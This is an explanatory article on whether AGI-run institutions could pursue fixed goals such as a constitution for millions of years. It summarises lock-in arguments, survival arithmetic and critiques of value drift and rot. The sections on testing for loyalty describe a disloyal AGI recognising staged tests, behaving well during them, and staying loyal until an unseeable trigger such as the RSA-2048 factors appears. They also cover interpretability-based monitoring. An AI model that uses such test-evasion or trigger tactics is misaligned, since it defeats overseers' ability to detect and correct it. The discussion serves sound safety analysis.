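# AGI-based institutions and durable long-run control: could machine-run bodies pursue fixed goals for millions of years?

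## What an AGI-based institution is and what lasting a million years demands

An AGI-based institution is an organisation in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) does the essential work, including deciding what to do and making others comply. AGI means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Governments, courts, companies and churches have always depended on people, who age, die and are replaced by successors who want somewhat different things. Some researchers argue that an organisation run by AGI could escape those limits and pursue one chosen goal for millions of years. Others doubt that anything so large and long-lived can keep its purpose.

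In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how an AGI-based institution could work. Suppose that, some time after AGI arrives, one country or alliance holds military power that nobody can challenge and wants a certain constitution to last indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI the means to do so. Either the AGI runs the country outright, or every military and police robot obeys the constitution and consults the AGI when its meaning is disputed. Copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, are kept in many separate places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Because the AGIs that handle daily business will learn and change over the centuries, the institution periodically runs an unchanged copy of the original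 AGI to check whether its successors still hold to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them directly, whereas today the Supreme Court has to interpret what they wrote.

The founders are the people who set up such a body and choose its goal, and the stored original is the saved AGI in its first approved state. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goal its makers intend, so that its failures are accidents and not sabotage. It comes before any question of how long the institution can last. An aligned enforcer may misjudge a case, even badly, but it does not look for ways to overthrow the constitution.

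Value drift is a change in the goals a system acts on that is not justified by its original goals. If citizens use the constitution's amendment procedure to rewrite the chapter on taxes, the AGI can enforce the new chapter without value drift. But suppose that after three centuries of hard cases, the AGI interprets "free election" in a way the founders would have rejected and no amendment allowed. That is value drift, even if every stored copy of the constitution is intact.

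A constitution is only one possible goal. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), the most detailed case for such institutions, also mentions a permanent ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. For that last goal, the founders might store a whole-brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular person's brain, instead of a text. The argument does not depend on emulation, since a newly designed AGI could study the founders' views at length and then apply them. It also does not require superintelligence. The paper assumes roughly human-level systems and allows for a delay between the first AGI and the first one stable enough to run such an institution.

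### Lock-in

Writers usually discuss this subject as "lock-in", but they disagree on what the word means. In *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's long-term potential, Ord (2020) describes losing that potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change".

If lock-in means that change is impossible, we have to specify for whom it is impossible. The AGI that enforces the constitution commands the army and the police, so it could abolish the document at any time, but it does not want to. Nothing is locked in if the AGI counts among those who might make the change, though everything may be if only the citizens count. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's wording for this reason. It forces a choice about which entities have which options, and that choice is hard to make for entities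 built to dislike certain changes.

Their own definition uses probabilities. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some moment if how it would turn out was notably uncertain beforehand, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course, but who still treats things like the weather or the genes of future people as random.

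On this account, a lock-in event need not freeze anything. Human extinction counts, and so does the point at which independent groups have launched settlers in so many directions that no one can coordinate them again. "Global value lock-in" is the narrower case in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much-reduced range and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that this definition does not distinguish between a rash ruler who fixes a first guess forever and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it probably won't change its mind, though it still could.

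MacAskill thinks this definition of lock-in is the best available, but he still finds the term awkward. It suggests that people cannot leave a state, whereas in the central cases people in power could leave and won't. If lock-in means that a state persists with high probability, it is unclear how much can vary before that state has ended. A society could, for example, be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. Some turning points also have lasting effects without preserving any particular arrangement. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of aligned superintelligence, the system of government might change many times, but which country had dominated could still matter ten thousand years later. There is also no sharp line at which uncertainty becomes "notable". He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily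 not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that predictably change how good that future is in expectation. AGI-based institutions are one of several mechanisms he lists, alongside immortality, the design of new minds and a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

The claim under examination requires the institution's pursuit of its goal to last. Lock-in is a little too broad a concept for this question. The constitutional AGI could collapse after five hundred years and still have locked in a great deal, if by then it had decided who settled the nearest stars. It could also keep one valley under the same law for ten million years while the rest of the world developed independently, which would lock in fairly little.

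### Feasible, likely, desirable

Finnveden and colleagues argue almost entirely about whether such an institution could be built, rather than whether anyone will or should build it. They make three claims, all conditional on AGI. First, detailed goals can be stored without loss. Second, with enough investment, an institution can pursue those goals competently and faithfully until something external stops it or the goals themselves require it to stop. Third, the institution could last for at least millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and armed it to defend itself.

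None of that implies that the constitution will ever exist. They write that perhaps almost no one would create an institution that its makers could not later change. But they also make an opposing argument, as does Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, and can never leave one, then given enough years it will enter one. MacAskill goes further and thinks it fairly likely that events within present lifetimes will have such lasting effects.

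An institution that enforced bad values forever would be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. But some permanence may be the only way to protect basic rights or to stop someone else from locking in something worse.

Whether such an institution is feasible depends partly on how much one is willing to sacrifice for it. In the discussion under the forum version of *AGI and lock in*, one commenter doubted that it makes sense to speak of technological feasibility without saying what would be lost. If the only workable method threw away 99% of the value the universe could hold, the commenter argued, that would be the more important thing to know. The commenter added that feasibility already seemed fairly clear if extreme sacrifices are allowed, though others might disagree. The point about sacrifice seems right. The claim that a body could pursue fixed goals for millions of years by giving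 up growth, new technology and philosophy is much weaker than the claim that a body anyone would want to run could do so, and an argument for the weaker claim does not establish the stronger one.

### Where the idea came from

The idea descends from the "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its domain. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In two sentences near the end of the note, Bostrom remarked that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challengers from emerging. Unlike a singleton, an AGI-based institution is defined by who staffs it rather than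 by its supremacy, so it may govern one country among many.

Other writers then asked how likely values were to become fixed for good. Finnveden and colleagues list discussions from 2014 onwards, including a 2020 essay by Brian Tomasik on whether future civilisation will eventually manage to preserve its goals. In July 2021 the physicist Jess Riedel, who had worked on the subject at Open Philanthropy, put his informal *Value lock-in notes* online. That November, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky reviewed his essay series, which had argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because societies of digital people could stay stable for billions of years. He conceded that his discussion of this stability was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only a link to Riedel's notes. He still thought lock-in was a real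 possibility, but added that a government able to achieve it might not choose to.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill suggested that values could become far more persistent if a single value system came to dominate the world. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that immortality, for example, falls far short of securing either stable values or a takeover. On 29 October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman posted a summary of the missing technical report, *AGI and Lock-In*, with links to the full document of about forty pages. Parts of it began as an unfinished report by Riedel, and the copy on Forethought's website is dated 12 October 2023. MacAskill's essay of August 2025 restates the report's argument, using the constitution as the example, and places it among the other mechanisms.

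### The arithmetic of survival

A million years is about two hundred times the span of written history, and intuition is a poor guide to what it asks of an institution. The calculation is short. Let *h* be the hazard rate: the chance that the institution ends, or stops pursuing its goal, in a given year if it has lasted until then. It survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, and *T* years with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. When *h* is small and constant, this is very nearly

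exp(−*hT*)

where exp is the exponential function. What counts is the product of hazard and time. When the two multiply to 1, the chance of survival is 37%. To reach 99%, the product must come down to about 0.01.

| Chance of ending in a given year | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts 1 million years | Lasts 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | practically zero | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | practically zero | practically zero |
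| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 90% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% | 0.005% |

An institution with a one in ten thousand chance of failing each year would be extremely reliable by human standards, but it would have virtually no chance of lasting a million years. To have a 99% chance of lasting that long, its chance of failing each year would have to be no more than about one in a hundred million.

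Finnveden and colleagues quote two figures on natural risk that can serve as benchmarks. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century, or one in a million a year. A constitution that faced the same natural risk as humanity, and no other danger, would thus have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to strike Earth in the past 100 million years, so strikes of that size happen roughly as often as the 99% target allows for failures from all causes combined.

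The target is hard to meet largely because it covers all causes together, and hazards from separate causes add up. If faulty hardware, value drift, revolt, foreign rivals and natural disasters threaten the constitution equally, each can be allowed to bring it down no more than about once in 500 million years. A design that nearly eliminates four of these hazards but leaves the fifth at once in 10,000 years would still be very unlikely to last a million years.

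Some risks arise only once, at the founding, so they are not part of the yearly hazard *h*. If the founders get alignment wrong, the institution pursues the wrong goal from the start, and later checks by the stored original cannot correct it because the original has the same flaw. To account for this risk, multiply the chance of staying faithful after a sound founding by the chance that the founding is sound. If the chance of a sound founding is 80%, the chance of a million faithful years cannot exceed 80%, however small *h* is.

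The hazard also need not stay constant, which helps the founders. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures itself for ten years, uses those years to become secure for twenty more, then forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each period has about an 84% chance of surviving all seventeen; at 95% each, the figure is 42%. This is much easier than holding the yearly hazard at one in a hundred million from the outset. The early entrenchment is easy to imagine, but the yearly hazard must roughly halve with each period. At 99% per period, the government must get through a last period of some 650,000 years with at most a 1% chance of failure, which requires a yearly hazard about as tiny as before.

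Confidence that a durable design exists is separate from the chance that such a design would survive. Someone might think it 50% likely that a sound design exists with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure each year, and 50% likely that every design fails within a few thousand years. They should give the constitution about a 50% chance of lasting a million years, and expect it either to fail early or to last a very long time. The percentages from Finnveden and colleagues are of this kind. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long in complete stagnation, with little need to learn anything that might disturb its values. Over billions or trillions of years, they also consider possible encounters with aliens, the need to leave Earth and unforeseen physical events. They think the arguments justify at least a 20% probability that a stable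 society lasting a trillion years is feasible.

No track record could show whether an institution will last a million years. Observing institutions for a combined *N* years without a failure rules out, at 95% confidence, only annual hazards above about 3/*N*. Establishing a hazard of one in a hundred million would therefore take about 300 million failure-free years. Founders could gather some of those years by running many copies of the constitutional AGI through simulated centuries and watching for drift. But the simulations would contain only the kinds of trouble their designers thought to include, and a flaw common to every copy might not appear in any run. The case that an institution can last a million years therefore has to rest on an account of each thing that could end it and what would prevent that.

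## The case that such institutions are feasible

Finnveden and colleagues begin with the record of past governments, which seems to count against their case. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god but one and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

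Proponents argue that states have fallen for a few recurring reasons, and that AGI would remove or weaken each one. Foreign powers invade, as the Spanish and their local allies invaded the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Rulers die, and their successors want different things. New technologies favour new values: farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. People also rebel, with or without the army's help. But a world government would have no foreign powers to fear, and AGIs do not age. An army of AGIs that shared the regime's goal would not join a coup, and a regime much stronger than its population could put down any revolt that lacked the army's help.

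It is unclear how much each of these causes mattered. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years. Both could be right, since most dictators may lose power before old age kills them, while a regime that outlasts several leaders may change mainly when one leader replaces another.

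History is therefore weaker evidence against the constitutional AGI than it appears, but it is not evidence in its favour. A state that fell to invaders after a hundred years cannot show whether something slower would have destroyed it over ten thousand. The paper states that its list of causes is not exhaustive. The case for feasibility rests mainly on its three claims: that founders can store a goal without loss, that AGI staff can pursue it faithfully, and that a dominant institution, one with uncontested military and economic power over its whole domain, can stop anything from disrupting it.

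### Storing a goal as a mind

Writing preserves words for thousands of years but leaves out most of what the writers thought. Nobody can work out what the people who wrote the Bible would have said about dilemmas that new technologies have created, because they did not record enough of their views. A written constitution has the same weakness. Its drafters may agree on the phrase "free election" and never discuss many cases in which its meaning is unclear.

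With AGI, the founders could store a mind that understands the constitution and can answer questions about new cases. They might spend years talking to the AGI about edge cases and the purpose of each clause. They could also leave it a huge archive about themselves, so that it could predict what they would have thought about something they never discussed.

Error correction would protect such a mind from small hardware faults. A rich enough institution could also keep copies of every AI system it depends on, along with the information and equipment needed to rebuild, in many places. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the institution.

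Not every goal can be preserved this way. Some values include a dislike of being locked in, and others require decision procedures that cannot stay stable for long. For example, if a constitution required each generation to discard the previous one's laws and write new ones, the AGI would have very little to preserve.

### An easier alignment problem

Storing the goal achieves nothing unless the staff act on it. Finnveden and his co-authors require an AGI that fails only by accident and is at least as good at achieving the goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human. An institution with copies everywhere can survive many accidents, but it might not survive sabotage by its own staff, who would know where all the copies are. A few kinds of accident could still be fatal, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the vacuum of space. Finnveden and his co-authors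 think these are rare and that an institution could be extremely careful about them.

"AGI and Lock-in" acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI and that many arguments suggest it will be very hard. It still maintains that AGI could eventually be more dependable than human officials. Most people want survival, status or sex as well as what their employer wants, whereas a designer who understood how goals form could build an AGI without competing desires. Supervisors could also test the AGI in thousands of simulated situations and perhaps read its thoughts directly.

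Founders would also face an easier alignment problem than the one that worries most alignment researchers. Human-level AI is enough to run the institution, so they need not align anything much smarter than themselves. Their AI also would not have to compete with unaligned AI, which a dominant institution could ban. The institution could use alignment methods too slow and expensive for any company racing its competitors, such as spending years studying how a single system works.

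The AGI's goals also do not have to match the founders' goals perfectly. An AGI that enforces a weapons ban can judge some borderline cases differently from its makers and still do its job, as long as it stops every flagrant violation and rarely interferes with normal life. Founders with more complicated values might accept an AGI that shares most of them, because the alternative is to pass power through many human generations and lose some of those values at each handover.

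The point about competition applies only once an institution is dominant. It can then use slow and wasteful alignment methods, but founders who need AGI to become dominant must trust it before they can slow down. *AGI and Lock-in* does not say how they should get through that period. In the paper's forum discussion, Michael Plant saw a tension between the paper and the common warning that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He expects AI to kill us because we will have to succeed on the first try without that textbook. *AGI and Lock-in* would still count alignment as feasible if it took the hundred years.

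Someone who thinks alignment is impossible has good reason to reject the claim about faithful staff, but should not expect politics to continue as before. If people keep building more capable and more numerous AI systems without learning to align them, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, unless humans agree not to build or use such systems. They leave open whether stable institutions would be possible after that.

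### Why faithful staff might drift

An AGI that starts out aligned can become misaligned as it learns. If its goals were stored in a separate file that learning never changed, the institution could protect the file with error correction and let the AGI learn without restriction. When Jim Buhler raised this possibility in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden agreed that it would make most of the paper's section on drift unnecessary.

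Human values appear to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, all of which change with experience. If an AGI's values are similar, learning on the job could cause them to drift even if every computation ran correctly. Error correction would not prevent this, because there would be no hardware fault to correct.

Individual AGIs may drift, so the design is meant to keep the institution steady even if they do. The systems that have changed least hold the most authority, and they monitor the systems that have learned most.

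The central idea is older than the paper. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim. Testers would give copies of one saved emulation psychological tests, put them in staged situations and observe their software directly until they clearly understood the emulation's loyalties. Each copy would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, which would prevent "ideological drift" (passage quoted in Hanson's *Shulman On Superorgs*, 2011).

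Emulations have drawbacks as staff, though. People's goals are partly about themselves, so a thousand copies of one founder might each pursue their own happiness and end up fighting one another. People's goals also drift in ways that a designed mind's need not. For both reasons, *AGI and Lock-in* focuses on newly designed AGI, which its authors also expect to arrive before emulations.

### One hard case, step by step

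In a hypothetical case, the constitution gives every adult citizen one vote. Four hundred years after the founding, a citizen has her brain emulated and starts ten thousand copies of the emulation, all of which apply to vote. The founders never discussed such a case.

The applications go to an AGI that keeps the electoral roll. This clerk needs little long-term memory, so the institution resets it often, perhaps every night, to a state that testers have examined thoroughly. The testers have checked how it handles deaths, changes of address and disputed birth dates, but not ten thousand applicants with the same childhood. The clerk's goal is to do what the institution's interpreters would want, and it asks them because it can't tell what that is in this case.

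The interpreters are judges started afresh from the stored original. A new judge cannot have drifted over the past four hundred years, because it has not experienced them, but it also knows nothing about them. Before it can rule, somebody has to explain what an emulation is, how quickly copies diverge and what it costs to make more.

This briefing could bias the judge. A judge that first hears about ten thousand thinking adults without a vote may lean differently from one that first hears about a rich woman who can manufacture voters. The institution therefore starts several judges and gives them the facts and arguments in different orders. Some of them advise on how to brief the rest. Then they all compare conclusions and discuss the case.

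If the judges still disagree, a majority vote removes drift that is effectively random. If each of seven judges had an independent 1% chance of having gone wrong, the chance that four or more had gone wrong would be about one in three million. This calculation depends on the failures being independent. A flaw in the stored original would affect all seven judges, and adding more would not help.

Suppose the judges decide, after months of study, that every copy may vote. The institution then has to ask whether they have learned something or drifted. Finnveden and colleagues say that the answer depends on the goal, but they give three warning signs:

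- The ruling contradicts something the original judge stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
- A less-informed copy of the judge hears a short, faithful summary and is confident that the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
- The ruling depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

The institution can look for a broken rule by having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed judge reject the ruling. In this case, one of them might report that anyone with enough money can now buy an election. A fresh judge who heard this would object, and the case would go back for more work.

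The authors admit that leaving out a crucial fact can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggest either defining "faithful" strictly or setting a very high bar before the less-informed judge may conclude that the better-informed one must be wrong. A high bar prevents constant false alarms, but it also lets through small changes, which could accumulate if the institution treated each ruling as part of the original constitution. It would be safer to start every case from the stored original and treat past rulings only as evidence.

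Suppose the judges now agree that the copies may not vote separately. Thousands of clerks need to know this, but learning it might affect them unexpectedly. So the institution first tells a few copies of the clerk and tests whether their goals have changed. If they pass, every clerk then resets to the updated version.

The judges might also never agree, or might become confused whenever they hear a certain argument. A cautious institution would then choose an imperfect but safe option, such as turning the copies away for now and letting the existing citizens settle the matter by amendment. It could also train weak AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from everyone else, which would be a small step towards freezing inquiry altogether.

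### Why the clerk asks

The clerk could instead have interpreted the constitution and ruled on the applications itself. Its supervisors would then need to check that its values had not drifted too far from the original. *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favours central interpretation when the goal is complex.

With one set of interpreters, the institution can spend enormous effort on getting each interpretation right. Supervision also becomes simpler. A supervisor can compare the clerk's predictions of the interpreters' rulings with the actual rulings, and separately check whether the clerk wants to follow them. Both checks are more precise than asking whether the clerk's values match a complicated constitution closely enough. Where the constitution is unclear, everyone gets the same answer. If a thousand regional offices each interpreted "citizen" for themselves, they might slowly come to disagree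 and eventually fight over it.

The obvious danger is that everything now depends on the interpreters. The paper suggests having several interpreting bodies that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling. That protects against the corruption of one body, but much less against a fault in the stored original if every body starts from the same copy. Founders could use different originals to avoid this, but that would bring back some of the disagreement that a central source was meant to prevent. Distance also limits the arrangement, since a system near another star would wait years for a reply.

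### Supervising the experienced

Some AGIs couldn't be reset every night because their work takes too long. An AGI engineer designing a new kind of power station, for example, may need to think about it for years. One proposal for such work is to find the smallest change to a trusted AGI that gives it the necessary skill, and then test the result thoroughly. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject would supervise the engineer and have to approve every new insight or design.

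These supervisors will not understand everything the engineer does, but they only need to understand enough to stop it from doing something catastrophic. Voting has to work differently here, because ten engineers asked to design a power station will produce ten designs, and no design will have a majority. One or a few systems propose plans, and a majority of the others must agree that a plan is safe, though not necessarily the best one. The paper compares this to militaries that require two operators to launch a nuclear weapon.

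Some human regimes have been quite stable even though their officials cared a lot about their own careers and families. An institution would start from a far better position if its AGI staff mostly shared its goal and it could reset, copy and test them. But human regimes have shown this stability for centuries at most, so the comparison is better evidence that the general method works than that it could work for a million years.

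### Testing for loyalty

All this depends on being able to tell a loyal AGI from a disloyal one. The simplest test is to put it in a simulated crisis and see what it does, for example whether it reports a staged coup. Testers can start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones if something looks suspicious.

A disloyal AGI will behave well in a staged crisis if it realises that it is being tested. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the testers will usually be at least as capable as the AGI, so they could find and remove any flaw in the simulation that it could spot. If it chose an action because the action was harmful, they would recognise the harm too.

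This works best if the institution never improves its AI. If it does, the testers will sometimes face a system more capable than they are. One proposed solution is to make each new system only slightly stronger than the last and have several testers with more processing power check its decisions. Its proponents describe this as a hope rather than an established result.

Testers can't stage some situations. For example, nobody has found the two primes whose product is the 617-digit number RSA-2048. An AGI could plan to stay loyal until somebody showed it those primes. It could check them with a single multiplication, but testers couldn't produce them in advance to see what it would do. Decades of experience would also take a lot of resources to simulate. One remedy is to supervise the AGI closely whenever it meets something it can recognise as unprecedented.

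Testers could also read the AGI's internal computations. They might see that an AGI in a simulated coup is trying to work out whether the coup is real, which is a bad sign even if it then behaves perfectly. They might also change its beliefs directly, so that it is certain nobody is testing it. During ordinary work, a supervisor could watch only the parts of the AGI's mind that show a change of goals. The supervisor could then notice the change without hearing the argument that caused it, which would matter if the argument might affect the supervisor too.

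This may take an enormous amount of work. The paper's deliberately rough calculation assumes that a human-level AGI can understand 50,000 of a network's parameters in 50 days. At that rate, one AGI would need about 2.7 million years to analyse a trillion parameters, and a million copies would need less than three years. The paper estimates that having a human-level model analyse all of its own parameters would cost within a couple of orders of magnitude of what it cost to train. A dominant institution could pay a hundred times the training cost for this, even if a company might refuse to.

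The calculation assumes that understanding each part is enough to understand the whole. The authors are less sure about transparency than about storage, but they think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay could eventually build highly transparent AGI. They also warn that AI systems may have moral status, in which case resetting them and testing them to breaking point might be very wrong. This does not make the design infeasible, because an unscrupulous founder might do both anyway.

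### Keeping control of force

The judges' ruling on the ten thousand copies has no effect if the army ignores it. Suppose the president expected the copies to vote for her, rejects the ruling and orders the army to keep her in office. Shulman discussed this kind of crisis in a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that in some Latin American countries, the president and the congress have opposed each other and the military has ended up choosing between them. Once machines make up most of the army and police, democracy depends on the loyalties of those machines.

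Shulman wants such machines to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to. They must also resist illegal attempts to change them, because otherwise the president could have technicians reprogram them and then repeat an order they had refused. Their original motives are therefore extremely important, since the robots might defend mistaken motives as firmly as good ones. Shulman proposes that rival factions examine those motives together and approve them by a large supermajority. He was discussing how democracies might survive the next few decades, but a constitution meant to last a million years would need the same protection.

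The claim about disruption concerns threats from outside the institution's staff. A dominant institution could build enough loyal AGIs to far outnumber all humans and all other AI systems. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that it could then watch anyone who might become dangerous, using few of its resources, and that a well-prepared AI civilisation could survive the natural disasters that threaten humans. According to the paper, the main limits are alien civilisations, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources and physical events that affect the whole universe.

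Dominance would also protect the institution against most new technologies. An invention may help a small faction grow, but it is unlikely to help a powerless group enough to defeat one that already controls nearly everything. The exception is a technology that leads citizens to want a different system. An institution that aims to stay in power, obey its citizens and avoid interfering with their beliefs would then have to give up one of these aims. The constitutional AGI avoids this problem only if the founders have decided in advance which aim comes first.

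### Other sources of stability

MacAskill accepts the argument for AGI-based institutions and adds other developments that might make values last. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably before settling in one slot. Constant change so far does not show that change will continue if its causes are about to disappear.

One of those things is death. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But emulations have a weakness as staff, because copies who each want personal power might stop cooperating once one of them has to give orders to the rest.

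Rulers may also be able to design future generations. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually choose the preferences of biological children too. A dictator could then rule a population that sincerely supported the regime and would never rebel, without needing to spy on anyone. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if each generation made sure that the next one agreed with it.

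Change would slow further as civilisation approached technological maturity, the point at which all major technologies have been invented. There would then be no new weapon or invention like the printing press to upset the existing order. Rulers would also have very good forecasts, so they would be less likely to lose power by mistake.

Karnofsky had earlier described a more extreme kind of control. If people lived as software in a virtual environment, whoever ran the servers could program the environment to reset whenever some key feature of society changed. That would prevent changes the program could detect, but someone would still have to specify which features mattered and keep the servers running.

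Given these possibilities, the elaborate system of judges and supervisors may not always be necessary. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might become stable by default if there were technological maturity, human immortality, alignment that lasts and takes few resources, and AI systems that were equally capable whatever their goals. No set of values would then have much of a competitive advantage over another. They describe this combination as "not very unlikely", but it still requires lasting alignment, which is the hardest part of their argument.

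### How confident they are

The authors do not hold every step with the same confidence.

| Claim | Their stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Founders can preserve detailed goals without loss | "Solid" |
| A dominant institution can prevent disruption | "Solid", with alien civilisations as the main exception |
| Founders can align AGI with a chosen goal | "Somewhat less certain"; the simpler version they need is likely solvable with enough time and investment |
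| The institution can keep AGI aligned | "Somewhat less certain"; more likely than not, it could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to |
| A civilisation can stay stable for millions of years on Earth | "Especially confident"; no figure given |
| A society can stay stable for a trillion years | At least 20% that this is feasible; more likely than not if aliens are left aside |

They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they have no argument that identifies and rules out every possible source of drift. That gap is significant when the target is one failure in a hundred million years.

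They are more confident about millions of years on Earth because an institution there could choose to stagnate, but stagnation would not help if the institution's AGIs were misaligned from the start.

In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, one co-author replied that lock-in would probably become feasible only after the world had become "extremely strange".

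## The case that every large system drifts and decays

Robin Hanson doubts that AGI would make as much difference as proponents expect. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations already have no natural lifespan, yet their values still change, often greatly. The values of an AGI official that never dies could change too. Software does not age, but people keep changing what it does, and it gets harder to maintain over the years.

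Keeping an AGI's goals separate from everything it learns would avoid this, but Hanson thinks there are good reasons to doubt such "value modularity". Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes one reason from a 2017 post by Hanson: as a system grows larger and more complex, many parts come to influence what it does, so it gets harder to isolate a small part that holds its values.

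The same could be true of a whole institution. Suppose the constitution gives every adult citizen one vote. Who actually votes depends on how the enforcing AGI understands "citizen", but also on the clerks' forms, the rules for briefing judges and how a database counts residents. An engineer who reorganises the database could take the vote away from thousands of people without anyone reconsidering the constitution.

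### How values drift

Hanson writes in "On Value Drift", a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that what happens in any region of the universe results from what the actors there want, how much power each of them has, and what the universe allows. A mind's values can change as it ages or learns (internal drift) or as it absorbs new values from the society around it (cultural drift). Power can also shift between actors who want different things (influence drift), so the values that govern a society can change even if nobody changes their mind.

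Influence drift is easy to overlook. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that the world's mix of values might settle down once machines do most of the work, because a machine can take on its owner's values more fully than a child or an employee does. Someone who owned 1% of the world's capital could then keep roughly 1% of the influence. Tomasik objected that some investments do better than others and that wars destroy some people's property but not others'. Christiano agreed that the shares would be constant only "in expectation", meaning on average across possible futures. In any actual history they would change. Something similar could happen inside the constitutional AGI's administration. If two regional offices read the law slightly differently and one region grows faster, its reading will decide more and more cases.

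Hanson allows that AIs could resist drift better than people do. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, he says it may be possible to build AIs whose values are small, modular, redundantly stored and insulated from the rest of the system. Such AIs might have much less internal and cultural drift, though he expects influence drift and competition to change the overall mix of values anyway. He also says we may someday be able to coordinate to "overrule the universe" on drift, but doubts that we are close enough to consider it. So he leaves open the possibility of stopping drift. An AGI-based institution with no rivals is an attempt at this kind of coordination, and his 2018 argument mainly gives reasons to think it would be very hard.

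He also compares the historical trend in values to a random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If an institution's values moved by one small step per century, they would typically be about 100 steps from the founders' values after a million years. A reader of the post added that a random walk with many possible directions may never return to its starting point, so founders could not count on later errors to undo earlier ones.

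This calculation assumes that each step starts from the previous one, as when a court reasons only from its latest precedents. Drift would not build up if the judges were repeatedly restarted from the stored original, provided that the rest of the institution followed their decisions.

### Why old systems rot

Besides drift, Hanson worries about "rot", in which a system gets worse at adapting, whatever its goals are. *Will World Government Rot?* starts with software. As users want new features and the hardware changes, programmers make haphazard adjustments, and parts of the program that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Every further change then takes more work because it might break something elsewhere, so the program changes less and less. Programmers can "refactor" it, tidying its structure without changing what it does. That helps for a while, but people almost always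 end up discarding large programs and writing new ones.

He thinks the same happens to legal systems. The emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. The law outlived the empire it was written for, but a different ruler was then using it.

The constitutional AGI would face this problem too. Suppose its judges issue ten lasting rulings a year. After ten years there are 100 rulings and 4,950 pairs of rulings that might conflict. After a thousand years there are 10,000 rulings and almost 50 million pairs. The rulings in most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but somebody has to know which ones do. AGI could search them far faster than human lawyers, so it could probably cope with much more complexity, but it could also create complexity much faster.

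A rotten system has rigid procedures, but these may not preserve its founders' fixed goal if the world it governs keeps changing. If altering the electoral software becomes too risky, clerks will find ways around it, and after a few centuries these workarounds may determine who votes.

In *Beware Macro Decay Modes*, Hanson observes that science and business seem to be improving even though individual scientists and firms decay. A market can renew itself because new firms replace old ones, but a world government would have no replacement, and Hanson fears that it would behave more like an ageing firm than a market. He notes that innovation falls sharply when a handful of firms dominate an industry, and that strong regulation has greatly raised the cost of nuclear power. A government without foreign rivals is also freer to spend its time on internal conflicts and on enriching insiders.

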